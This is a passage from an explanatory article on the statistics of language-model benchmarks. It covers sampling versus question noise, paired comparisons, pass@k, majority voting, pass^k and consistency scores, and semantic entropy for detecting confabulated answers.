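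Pooling also understates uncertainty when a language model judges the same item several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports tests with ten ratings per item. On one benchmark, the ICC among items with the same true label was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In the median case across all the tests, pooling made the standard error about 2.7 times too small. Adding more ratings would help little, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/ICC independent ratings, which is two when the ICC is 0.5.

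Related questions cause a similar problem even with one sample each. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions based on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for these groups raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34. Resampling the answers cannot remove this additional question noise.

### A measured limit on repetition

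In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of noise for 16 models from five providers. They took the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, at temperature 0.3 where the provider allowed it. GPT-4.1 returned nothing for one problem under one of the prompts, so the researchers dropped that problem for every model, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 attempts. An attempt counted as correct only if LeetCode's judge accepted the program.

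On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median ICC was 0.744, much closer to model A's than to model B's. This median and those below are for the detailed prompt and cover 14 models. Zhou and colleagues left out one model because its users could not set the temperature, and another because its limit on output length had changed partway through.

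The pooled 95% interval was about half as wide as the correct interval for new problems and about twice as wide as the correct one for these 99. GPT-4.1, which scored almost the same as the imaginary models, is a typical case. The widths below are measured from the bottom of the interval to the top.

| Model | Score | ICC | Pooled interval | Correct for new problems | Correct for these 99 | Most that repetition can narrow the interval for new problems |
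|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 6.9 points | 13.3 points | 4.4 points | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 8.6 points | 18.2 points | 4.1 points | 12% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 8.4 points | 18.6 points | 1.9 points | 2% |

In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. The correct interval contained it about 95% of the time.

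The last column of the table follows from the variance formula. Going from one sample to infinitely many reduces the variance from (Q + S)/N to Q/N, a factor of 1 + S/Q, or 1/ICC. Zhou and colleagues call this factor the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

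Most of the gain from repeated runs comes within the first five. For GPT-4.1, the standard error for new problems is about 5.0 points with one run, 4.5 with five and 4.4 with infinitely many. Adding about 29 problems, attempted once each, would reduce the error as much as unlimited runs on the original 99.

Zhou and colleagues stress that the ceiling is specific to this benchmark and temperature. It was nearly the same for both prompts, but a higher temperature or a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty for the models would probably increase sampling noise. For the agents that Mustahsan and colleagues tested, the same formula gives higher ceilings of 12% to 45% on GAIA and 16% to 30% on FRAMES.

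Zhou and colleagues also ranked the models and tested which neighbours they could tell apart. They used a *bootstrap*, which simulates drawing a new benchmark by picking 99 problems at random from the original 99, with repeats allowed. They then redrew the five attempts on each chosen problem in the same way and recalculated every model's score. If one model scored higher than its neighbour in at least 97.5% of these simulated benchmarks, they counted the pair as separated at the 95% level.

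The data could separate only three of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. The scores in those three pairs differed by 6.9 to 8.3 points, while those in the other 12 differed by at most 5.5. The data could not separate the top three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Neighbours are the hardest pairs to tell apart, so this does not make the whole ranking meaningless. For every model but one, the 95% range of possible ranks covered two to four places.

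The result also depends on what is being estimated. Based on the variances that Zhou and colleagues published, nine of the 15 gaps between neighbours are larger than chance variation in sampling alone would readily explain. Someone interested only in these 99 problems could therefore rank most of the neighbouring pairs.

### Paired comparison

When two models answer the same questions, some of the question noise cancels. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so the difference between them changes less than either score does. To use this, a *paired comparison* subtracts one model's average mark from the other's on each question and measures how much those differences vary.

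For models 1 and 2, with K samples per question from each,

variance of the difference = (Q₁ + Q₂ − 2C + (S₁ + S₂)/K) / N

where C is the covariance of their success probabilities across questions. C is positive when both models tend to find the same questions hard. An unpaired comparison omits the 2C term and so overstates the noise. The sampling terms don't cancel, because each model's chance errors are independent of the other's.

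If a developer changes model A so that it still solves its usual 60 questions and now always solves 8 more, an unpaired comparison gives the 8-point gain a standard error of 6.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance. A paired comparison lowers the standard error to 2.7 points because the difference is zero on 92 of the 100 questions. If the developer instead raises model B's chance of solving each question from 0.60 to 0.68, pairing doesn't help, because every question is equally hard for B. The standard error is still 6.8 points with one run, but falls to 2.1 with ten samples per question.

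Pairing also helped in a comparison of real models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The best and worst differed by only 5.3 points. If all six were equally good, differences this large would arise by chance 1.3% of the time according to a statistical test that ignores which question each mark belongs to, and 0.05% according to one that pairs the models' marks by question.

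Wang recommends combining pairing with repetition and illustrates the effect on HumanEval's 164 problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of them, the approximate figures are:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many samples | 4 points | 8 points |
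| Paired, one sample per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many samples | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing leaves the sampling noise of both models in place, and repetition leaves the question noise, so neither method reduces the total noise much by itself.

Wang applied paired comparisons to more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that sampling noise usually exceeded question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 samples per problem, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the sampling part. Wang attributes this to similar training, which leads models of similar overall ability to do poorly on the same questions.

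The potential gain from resampling was larger still for two models trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, the part of the standard error due to the choice of questions was about a sixth of the part due to sampling answers. With one answer per question, the models' scores differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a difference. Averaging over five successive versions of each model saved during training raised this to 3.5 standard errors. The increase doesn't come purely from resampling, because averaging over versions also smooths out chance effects of training.

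A small standard error lets a tester detect differences that may be too small to matter. Wang notes that with enough samples, a tester could establish that a model with a 61% chance of answering each question correctly is better than one with a 60% chance. Pairing is also awkward for leaderboards, because a paired standard error applies to a specific pair of models, so one error bar per model can't cover every comparison. For readers who see only single-run scores, Wang offers the rule of thumb that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. On 500 questions with scores near 60%, that is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.3 points could easily be due to chance.

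### Do the two findings conflict?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that repetition helps little, while Wang recommends it for detecting much smaller differences. Most of the disagreement arises because the two claims concern different quantities. The 23% limit applies to the interval around one model's score, and Wang's recommendation concerns the difference between two models.

Wang's figures for 150 models on SWE-bench Verified show both patterns. A single score has a typical standard error of 2.2 points, and question noise alone would give 1.8. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the interval by only about 18%, which is within the range that Zhou and colleagues found. The difference between two models has a standard error of 1.9 points, and question noise alone would give 0.22, so repetition could remove nearly all of the error. The results are similar on SWE-bench Pro, a related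 set of 731 coding tasks. The standard error there is 1.6 points for a single score, and question noise alone would give 1.3. For a difference, the corresponding figures are 1.5 and 0.25.

But this does not explain why Zhou and colleagues could distinguish so few neighbouring models. Their bootstrap used the same problems for every model, so it was already a paired comparison, and it included five runs.

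The reported results do not show how the variance of a difference divides between sampling noise and question noise, but they allow a rough estimate. Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.3 points more than QwQ-Plus and scored higher in 98.9% of the imitation benchmarks. If the differences followed a bell curve, their standard error was about 3.6 points. Sampling noise over five runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Since variances add and standard errors do not, this leaves roughly 3 points for question noise. The same calculation gives about 3 points for the other two separated pairs.

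| Standard error, in points | Question noise | Sampling noise with one run |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4.1's score | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, difference between neighbours | about 3 | 2.0 to 3.5 |
| Wang, one score on SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Wang, difference on SWE-bench Verified | 0.22 | 1.9 |

Pairing therefore helped in the LeetCode data too. It reduced question noise for those three pairs from between 4.8 and 6.6 points to about the size of the sampling noise in a single run. After five runs, the sampling noise had fallen to between 0.9 and 1.6 points, and most of the remaining noise came from the choice of problems. If other pairs had about the same question noise, gaps below roughly 6 points would stay unresolved no matter how many times the models were run. All 12 unresolved gaps were smaller than that.

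The remaining difference is that pairing removed much more of the question noise in Wang's data, probably because the models compared there were more alike. Question noise can fall from 1.8 points in each score to 0.22 in the difference only if the two models' success probabilities have a correlation of about 0.99 across tasks. We would expect a correlation that high between closely related models, such as successive versions of one model. In the three LeetCode pairs, the correlation was roughly 0.65 to 0.8.

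Temperature probably matters as well. Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short Python programs. Question noise was the larger part of the paired variance at 0.2, and sampling noise was the larger part at 0.8, but the total stayed about the same. Wang's general finding is strongest for temperatures between 0.7 and 1, whereas Zhou and colleagues used 0.3. Rerunning their 16 models at 0.8 would show how much of the gap between the two studies comes from temperature and how much from the models.

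Repeated runs are therefore most useful when a developer compares two versions of one model at an ordinary temperature. The versions share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so comparing them question by question removes nearly all the noise from the choice of questions. For a leaderboard of rival models, the first few runs help, but further precision requires more questions.

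## Averages, pass@k, majority votes and pass^k

A tester who collects several samples per question can do more than average the marks. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. *Maj@k* is the probability that the most frequent answer among k samples is correct. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k samples are correct. Testers calculate the chosen score for each question and then average it over the benchmark.

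These scores describe different uses of a model, and two models that tie on one score can differ widely on another. An extreme example is model A, which always solves the same 60 of 100 questions, and model B, which solves each question with probability 0.6.

| Score | Situation it describes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | A user asks once | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | A checker picks out a correct answer if there is one | 60% | 99% |
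| maj@5 | The system returns the most frequent answer | 60% | 68%, with one possible wrong answer |
| pass^5 | All five attempts must succeed | 60% | 8% |

A's marks never change, so every way of combining them gives 60%. B fails a question five times in a row with probability 0.4⁵, or 1%, and solves it five times in a row with probability 0.6⁵, or 8%. B's majority score also depends on what its wrong answers are. On true/false questions there is only one wrong answer, so B needs at least three correct samples out of five, which happens 68% of the time. If B's wrong answers were all different, two correct samples would win the vote, and maj@5 would be 93%.

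### The mean score

The mean score suits a user who asks once and uses whatever comes back. On each question, the unbiased estimate of the success probability p is c/n, where c of the n samples are correct. The mean also suits most work with agents, because an attempt can be slow and expensive. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an engineer who gives a coding agent a task normally runs it once and needs it to work.

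### Pass@k and the need for a checker

If the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for one question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score became standard through a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI on Codex, an early model for writing programs. It suits programming because a developer can generate ten programs, run the same tests on each and keep one that passes. A mathematician can do the same with a proof checker. But someone who asks for medical advice five times and gets one correct answer has no such way to tell which one it is.

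Even in programming, users can expect to match a pass@k score only if their checker is as good as the benchmark's grader. SWE-bench Verified grades solutions with tests that the agent doesn't see. A developer with weaker tests might accept a wrong program before reaching the correct one, and would then do worse than the pass@k score suggests.

Chen and colleagues also gave an unbiased way to estimate the score from n samples, where n is at least k. Consider every possible group of k samples out of the n. Write C(n, k) for the number of such groups. If c samples are correct, C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is

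pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose 3 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. There are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. It is unbiased because each group consists of k independent samples, so its probability of containing a correct one is exactly pass@k. If no sample is correct, the estimate is zero, but as Milletarì and Kundu note, that doesn't prove that the model can never solve the question.

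The samples must be separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe a mistake in which testers enter the number of unit tests as n and the number of tests passed as c. A single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither program works. On synthetic data with three imaginary agents, the mistake raised scores from 0–0.13 to 0.96–0.98. Jiang and colleagues call the correctly calculated score "reliability@k", an unfortunate name because it is still the chance of at least one success in k attempts. An agent that fails 60% of the time scores 92% on it at k = 5.

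### Why a large k rewards guessing

As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% on every question the model has any chance of getting right. On a question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, guessing gives 0.5% at k = 5 but 63% at k = 1,000.

In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use pass@k to judge a training method meant to make models try more varied solutions. They recommend values of k between 2 and 32 because, they argue, a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer and makes models harder to tell apart. But the sensible limit depends on how easy the answers are to guess. One of their benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, is a set of science questions that normally have four options, and random guessing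 in that format would score 99.99% on pass@32. On a competition problem with a thousand possible answers, random guessing with the same k would score about 3%.

### Self-consistency: letting the samples vote

When no checker is available, a system can compare the samples with each other. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency* in 2022 as a way to get better answers from a model, and maj@k measures how well it works. The method has three steps:

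1. The system gives the model the same question several times, asks it to reason before answering, and samples at a temperature above 0 so that the reasoning varies.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each sample and ignores the reasoning.
3. The program counts identical answers and returns the most frequent one.

Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, use this method to work out which database entry a name refers to. In the sentence "Mercury completes an orbit in 88 days", for example, the name could mean the planet, the chemical element or a singer. The model reasons about up to ten numbered candidates and gives the number of its choice. The system then takes a vote over ten samples. If six samples choose the planet, three the element and one the singer, the system returns the planet.

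Majority voting assumes that different lines of sound reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to various wrong ones. It also needs answers that a program can recognise as identical. Numbers and multiple-choice options work well, but two essays or two long programs will almost never match.

Voting can give a different answer from greedy decoding because it adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the same answer. In the earlier example of three openings, greedy decoding was always right because the most likely opening, at 0.4, led to the right answer. If the other two openings both lead to the same wrong answer, that answer has a total probability of 0.6, and a vote over many samples will select it.

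With more samples, each answer's share of the votes gets closer to the probability that the model gives that answer. The majority vote therefore settles on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. As the number of samples grows, the success rate of voting approaches 100% on questions where the correct answer is the most likely and 0% on questions where some wrong answer is more likely.

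A majority vote over many samples can tend to be right on one question and wrong on another, even if the model has the same success probability of 0.4 on both. Suppose that on the first question, the model gives each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2, so the correct answer is the most likely. On the second, it gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1, so the most likely answer is wrong.

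| Number of samples | pass@k on either question | maj@k, wrong answers at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 | maj@k, wrong answers at 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 51% | 39% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | about 99% | about 14% |

A majority vote picks the correct answer when the model's mistakes are scattered across many different answers, even if the model is wrong more often than right. But if one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong, even though at least one sample is almost certain to be correct. Agreement among samples is therefore a sign of correctness only to the extent that the model's most likely answers tend to be right.

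### Estimating maj@k, and the gap to pass@k

The tester can estimate the other scores from the number of correct samples alone, but estimating maj@k also requires keeping the wrong answers. Haffoudhi and colleagues take a vote in every group of k samples. A group scores 1 if the correct answer wins outright, 0 if it loses, and 1 divided by the number of tied answers if it ties for first place. The vote excludes samples with no readable answer. The average over all groups is an unbiased estimate of maj@k when the system breaks ties at random.

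Suppose 4 of 10 samples are correct. The estimate of maj@5 is 26% if the other six all give the same wrong answer, and 60% if they split evenly among three different wrong answers. The estimate of pass@5 is 98% in both cases.

The gap between pass@k and maj@k is the share of cases in which the model produced a correct answer but it did not win the vote. Haffoudhi and colleagues describe this gap as the room for improvement that voting leaves. A better way to choose among the same samples, such as a good checker, could recover some or all of it, but no method that only picks from the samples can do better than pass@k. For model B on true/false questions, the gap at k = 5 is 31 points. For model A it is zero, because A never produces a correct answer on the questions it fails.

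On questions with few possible answers, though, much of a large gap may come from lucky guesses rather than hidden ability. One way to tell is to read the reasoning in the correct samples that lost the vote.

### Pass^k and tasks that must succeed every time

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer-service requests. Companies receive the same request from many customers and need the agent to handle it correctly each time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three attempts and denies the same request in two, under the same policy. One customer then gets a refund that another is denied, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

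For one question, the score is p^k, which falls quickly as k grows. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. To raise that to 95%, it needs a 99% chance of success on each attempt.

Pass^k measures success on repeated attempts at the same task. A user who asks five different questions drawn at random has about an 8% chance of getting five correct answers from either model A or model B, so A's advantage on pass^5 appears only when the same question is repeated.

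The unbiased estimate counts the groups of k samples in which every sample is correct:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If 7 of 10 samples are correct, 21 of the 252 groups of five contain only correct answers, which gives 8%.

Milletarì and Kundu show that raising the observed success rate to the k-th power overestimates pass^k on average whenever k is above 1 and the true success probability is strictly between 0 and 1. With 7 correct out of 10 and k = 5, this method gives 0.7⁵, or 17%, about twice the unbiased estimate of 8%. The bias arises because overestimating the success rate raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the observed rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The observed rate is correct on average, but its fifth powers are 0.01 and 0.33, which average 0.17 instead of the true 0.08.

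Model B's true pass^5 is 7.8%, but the shortcut's estimate averages 19% with five samples per question, 13% with ten and 10% with twenty. The shortcut also underestimates pass@k, though by less in this case. With ten samples, its estimate of B's pass@5 averages 97% instead of 99%.

A more serious error is to apply the formula to the benchmark's mean score. Both models would then get 0.6⁵, or 8%, on pass^5, even though A's true score is 60%. The tester has to calculate pass^5 for each question and then average the results.

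### How precise the estimates are

Milletarì and Kundu also derive exact formulas for the sampling noise in these estimates. For pass^k on one question with n samples, the variance is the sum, over r from 1 to k, of

w(r) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)),

where w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k). This weight is the probability that two groups of k, chosen at random from the n samples, have exactly r samples in common. It matters because the estimate is an average over overlapping groups. Groups that share samples tend to succeed or fail together, so 252 groups carry much less information than 252 separate sets of attempts would. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

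For model B, with ten samples on each of 100 questions, the formulas give these standard errors:

| Score | True value | Standard error from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 60.0% | 1.5 points |
| pass@5 | 99.0% | 0.4 points |
| pass^5 | 7.8% | 1.3 points |

The error on pass^5 is a little smaller than the error on the mean score, but it is about a sixth of pass^5 itself. On a single question, the standard error of pass^5 is 13 points, so ten samples give very little information about whether the model can solve that question five times in a row.

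The tester doesn't know p and has to use the observed rate in the formula. When all samples are correct or all are wrong, this gives a standard error of zero, which is too low. These formulas also cover only sampling noise, so for a claim about similar questions, the standard error must also include question noise, as with the mean score.

### Measured gaps in coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@5 and pass^5 from their ten runs of each agent on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares two of their results with the scores the agent would get if it had the same success probability on all 500 tasks, like model B. An agent like model A would have the same value in all three columns.

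| | Mean score | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Same mean, every task equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Same mean, every task equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both agents fall between the extremes and are closer to A. For DeepSWE-preview, the scores imply that all five attempts succeed on 15.5% of tasks, all five fail on 47.1%, and the results are mixed on the remaining 37.4%. For Devstral-2, the figures are 49.1%, 23.8% and 27.1%.

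A company with a good automatic checker could therefore get a working solution from DeepSWE-preview on more than half the tasks, but one that needed the agent to succeed five times out of five could rely on it for fewer than one task in six. The mean of 34.4% would be a poor estimate for either company.

Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that stronger models find solutions more consistently, since Devstral-2 has smaller gaps. These two results don't establish this, because the agents used different scaffolds as well as different models.

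### Better averages without more solvable tasks

Several scores together can show what kind of improvement a change has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They tested it on Thinkingbox, a set of business tasks with about 100 in each of five areas. The mean score rose in every area. The smallest gain was in retail, from 64.0% to 67.9%, and the largest was in banking support, from 47.9% to 62.4%.

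Pass@5, however, did not differ statistically significantly between the two versions, and pass@20 was almost the same. Pass^k rose more noticeably. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and did little to help it solve new ones. This reading is reasonable, although pass@20 leaves little room to see improvement on tasks the original model already solved fairly often.

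The gains were also uneven. Of the 104 banking tasks, 69 had a higher observed success rate after training, 28 had a lower one and 7 were unchanged. The difference was statistically significant for 46 tasks, far more than the roughly five expected by chance at the 95% level. A company that relied on a task that got worse would not learn this from the average.

### Consistency as a score of its own

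A model can score badly on pass^k either by failing often or by being erratic. To measure erratic behaviour separately, Rabanser and colleagues define *outcome consistency* as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate on the task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it solves half the time counts as 0. Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.04.

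Consistency, the average of (2p − 1)², equals 1 − 4S, where S is the within-question variance from the discussion of sampling noise. The chance that two samples on the same question get the same verdict is (1 + consistency)/2.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping the other 24 airline tasks because of errors. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but outcome consistency improved little and stayed low even for the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between attempts.

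The lag between accuracy and consistency may also come partly from how consistency is defined. An agent that fails every task every time has perfect consistency. If a better model succeeds in half of its attempts at a task that an older model always failed, accuracy rises and consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Such a drop may be a normal stage in learning to do harder tasks. Pass^k avoids this problem because it never falls when a success probability rises.

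Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. For model B, whose true consistency is 0.04, five runs give 0.23 on average. The expected result for any model is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true value. This doesn't favour one model over another, but it shrinks every difference between models by a fifth, so real gains over time would be somewhat larger than the measured ones. The corrected estimate of S removes the bias.

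The published paper differs from an earlier preprint on outcome consistency. In the acknowledgements, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the preprint's calculation, but they don't say what it was. Consistency figures from the preprint are worth checking against the published version.

Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and a model in training needs to try new approaches to improve. They reply that users can give consistency less weight, or none, where it conflicts with their aims. The objection applies more to their other measures, which compare the steps an agent takes. Outcome consistency compares only success and failure, so a brainstorming tool that gave different but useful ideas every time would still get a perfect score.

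### Between one success and all successes

Pass@k requires one success in k samples and pass^k requires k, but many uses need something in between. *G-Pass@k* measures the probability that at least a share τ of the k samples is correct, where the tester chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1. It equals pass@k when τ is very low and pass^k when τ = 1. To estimate it, the tester counts the groups of k samples that contain enough correct answers.

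With five samples, model B scores 99% if at least one success is required, 91% for two, 68% for three, 34% for four and 8% for five. Model A scores 60% at every threshold. The scores across all thresholds reveal more about a model than any single score, but anyone who publishes just one has to justify the threshold.

### The case for dropping pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should rank models by a Bayesian estimate of the mean score instead of pass@k. A Bayesian method starts with an assumption about which values are plausible and updates it with the data. If every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, then after c correct answers in n samples the estimate for that question is (c + 1)/(n + 2). The model's score is the average of these estimates over the questions, and it comes with a *credible interval*, the Bayesian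 counterpart of a confidence interval.

When models have the same number of samples, this estimate ranks them in the same order as the plain average, because it moves every score towards 50% by the same rule. Its advantage is that it measures uncertainty better. If five samples out of five are correct, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Bayesian estimate is 86% with a standard deviation of 12 points. The method also extends to partial credit, with a separate probability for each grade an answer can receive.

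The starting assumption distorts the estimate when samples are few. With five samples per question, model A's estimated score is 57% instead of 60%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, although A's score on these questions never varies. The interval also leaves out question noise.

Hariri and colleagues tested how quickly rankings settle, using 11 models on problems from four mathematics competitions, with 80 samples per problem. They treated the ranking by average score over all 80 samples as correct and counted how many samples each method needed to reach that ranking and stay there. On HMMT, the average score needed about 44 samples and the pass@k scores about 70. On BrUMO, they needed 27 and 49. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the pass@k rankings often never matched that ranking.

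This is good evidence against using pass@k as a stand-in for the mean score, but weaker evidence against pass@k itself, because the test treats the ranking by mean score as correct. Models A and B tie on the mean score, yet B is far ahead on pass@5, and taking more samples should not make the mean score and pass@5 rank them the same way. In a simulation with known success probabilities, Hariri and colleagues found that all the methods eventually reached the same ranking, but this result depends on the probabilities they chose.

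Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its uncertainty, so testers have to rely on slow simulations. The formulas Milletarì and Kundu published in November 2026 remove that objection. For a company with a dependable checker and the budget for several attempts, pass@k is still the number that predicts its results.

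## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement in meaning

Majority voting rarely works on free text because few answers match exactly. *Semantic entropy* instead groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Its purpose is to flag answers that may be wrong, without using an answer key, rather than to choose an answer as voting does.

### One answer in many wordings

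*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ p ln p. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Treating every different string as a different answer overstates a model's uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of France. If it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now names Paris 90% of the time. Adding the two Paris probabilities before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

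Longer answers make the problem worse. Thinking Machines got 80 different Feynman biographies from one prompt, and entropy over strings would treat them as 80 different answers.

### The algorithm

The grouping relies on *entailment*. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Warsaw" entails "She was born in Poland", but not the reverse, so the two don't mean the same thing. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. The procedure is:

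1. Sample several answers to the question, often ten, at a temperature above 0.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group. An entailment model, which can be a small specialised classifier or a general language model, tests both directions.
4. Add the answer to a group if both tests succeed. If no group fits, start a new one.
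5. Assign each group a probability and compute the entropy over the groups.

The entailment model takes the question as input along with each answer, because an answer like "Paris" doesn't make a claim on its own. When Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier by hand on 300 answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

There are two ways to assign the probabilities. The count version uses the share of samples in each group. Suppose ten answers form groups of 6, 3 and 1. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

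−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

If all ten answers are equivalent, there is one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ in meaning, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. Semantic entropy also captures more than *agreement*, the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 and groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 both have an agreement of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.90 and 1.23.

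The other version uses the probabilities the model gave the tokens in each answer. Multiplying them together would make every long answer look improbable, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses their geometric mean, a kind of average probability per token. Each group's share is the sum of its answers' values divided by the total over all groups. If the six answers in the first group have a value of 0.5 each, the three in the second 0.4 each and the last one 0.3, the group totals are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.3. The shares are then 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, and the entropy is 0.80 nats. The count version works with any model that returns text, and Farquhar and colleagues found it performed about as well.

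### AUROC, the usual measure of a detector

Researchers test semantic entropy as a detector of wrong answers, usually by measuring its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

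Suppose a model gives three wrong answers, with semantic entropies of 0.90, 0.61 and 0, and two right ones, with 0.33 and 0. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in four pairs, the same entropy in one and the lower in one. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers. A company that wants to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer still has to choose a threshold, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a tolerable number of false alarms at that threshold.

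### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested four models from OPT, an early open family, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The models answered TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory, while CoQA's questions were about a passage they could read. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and marked an answer correct if it shared enough of its word sequence with the reference answer.

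For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than entropy over strings. Using the number of groups as the score gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings on questions it got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right.

In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues focus on *confabulations*, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned in training, because semantic entropy cannot detect these.

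They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of 400 questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. The models received no supporting passages, which would have made the questions too easy. For each question, they took one answer sampled at temperature 0.1 as the model's answer and had GPT-4 mark it. They then calculated the entropy from ten more answers sampled at temperature 1.

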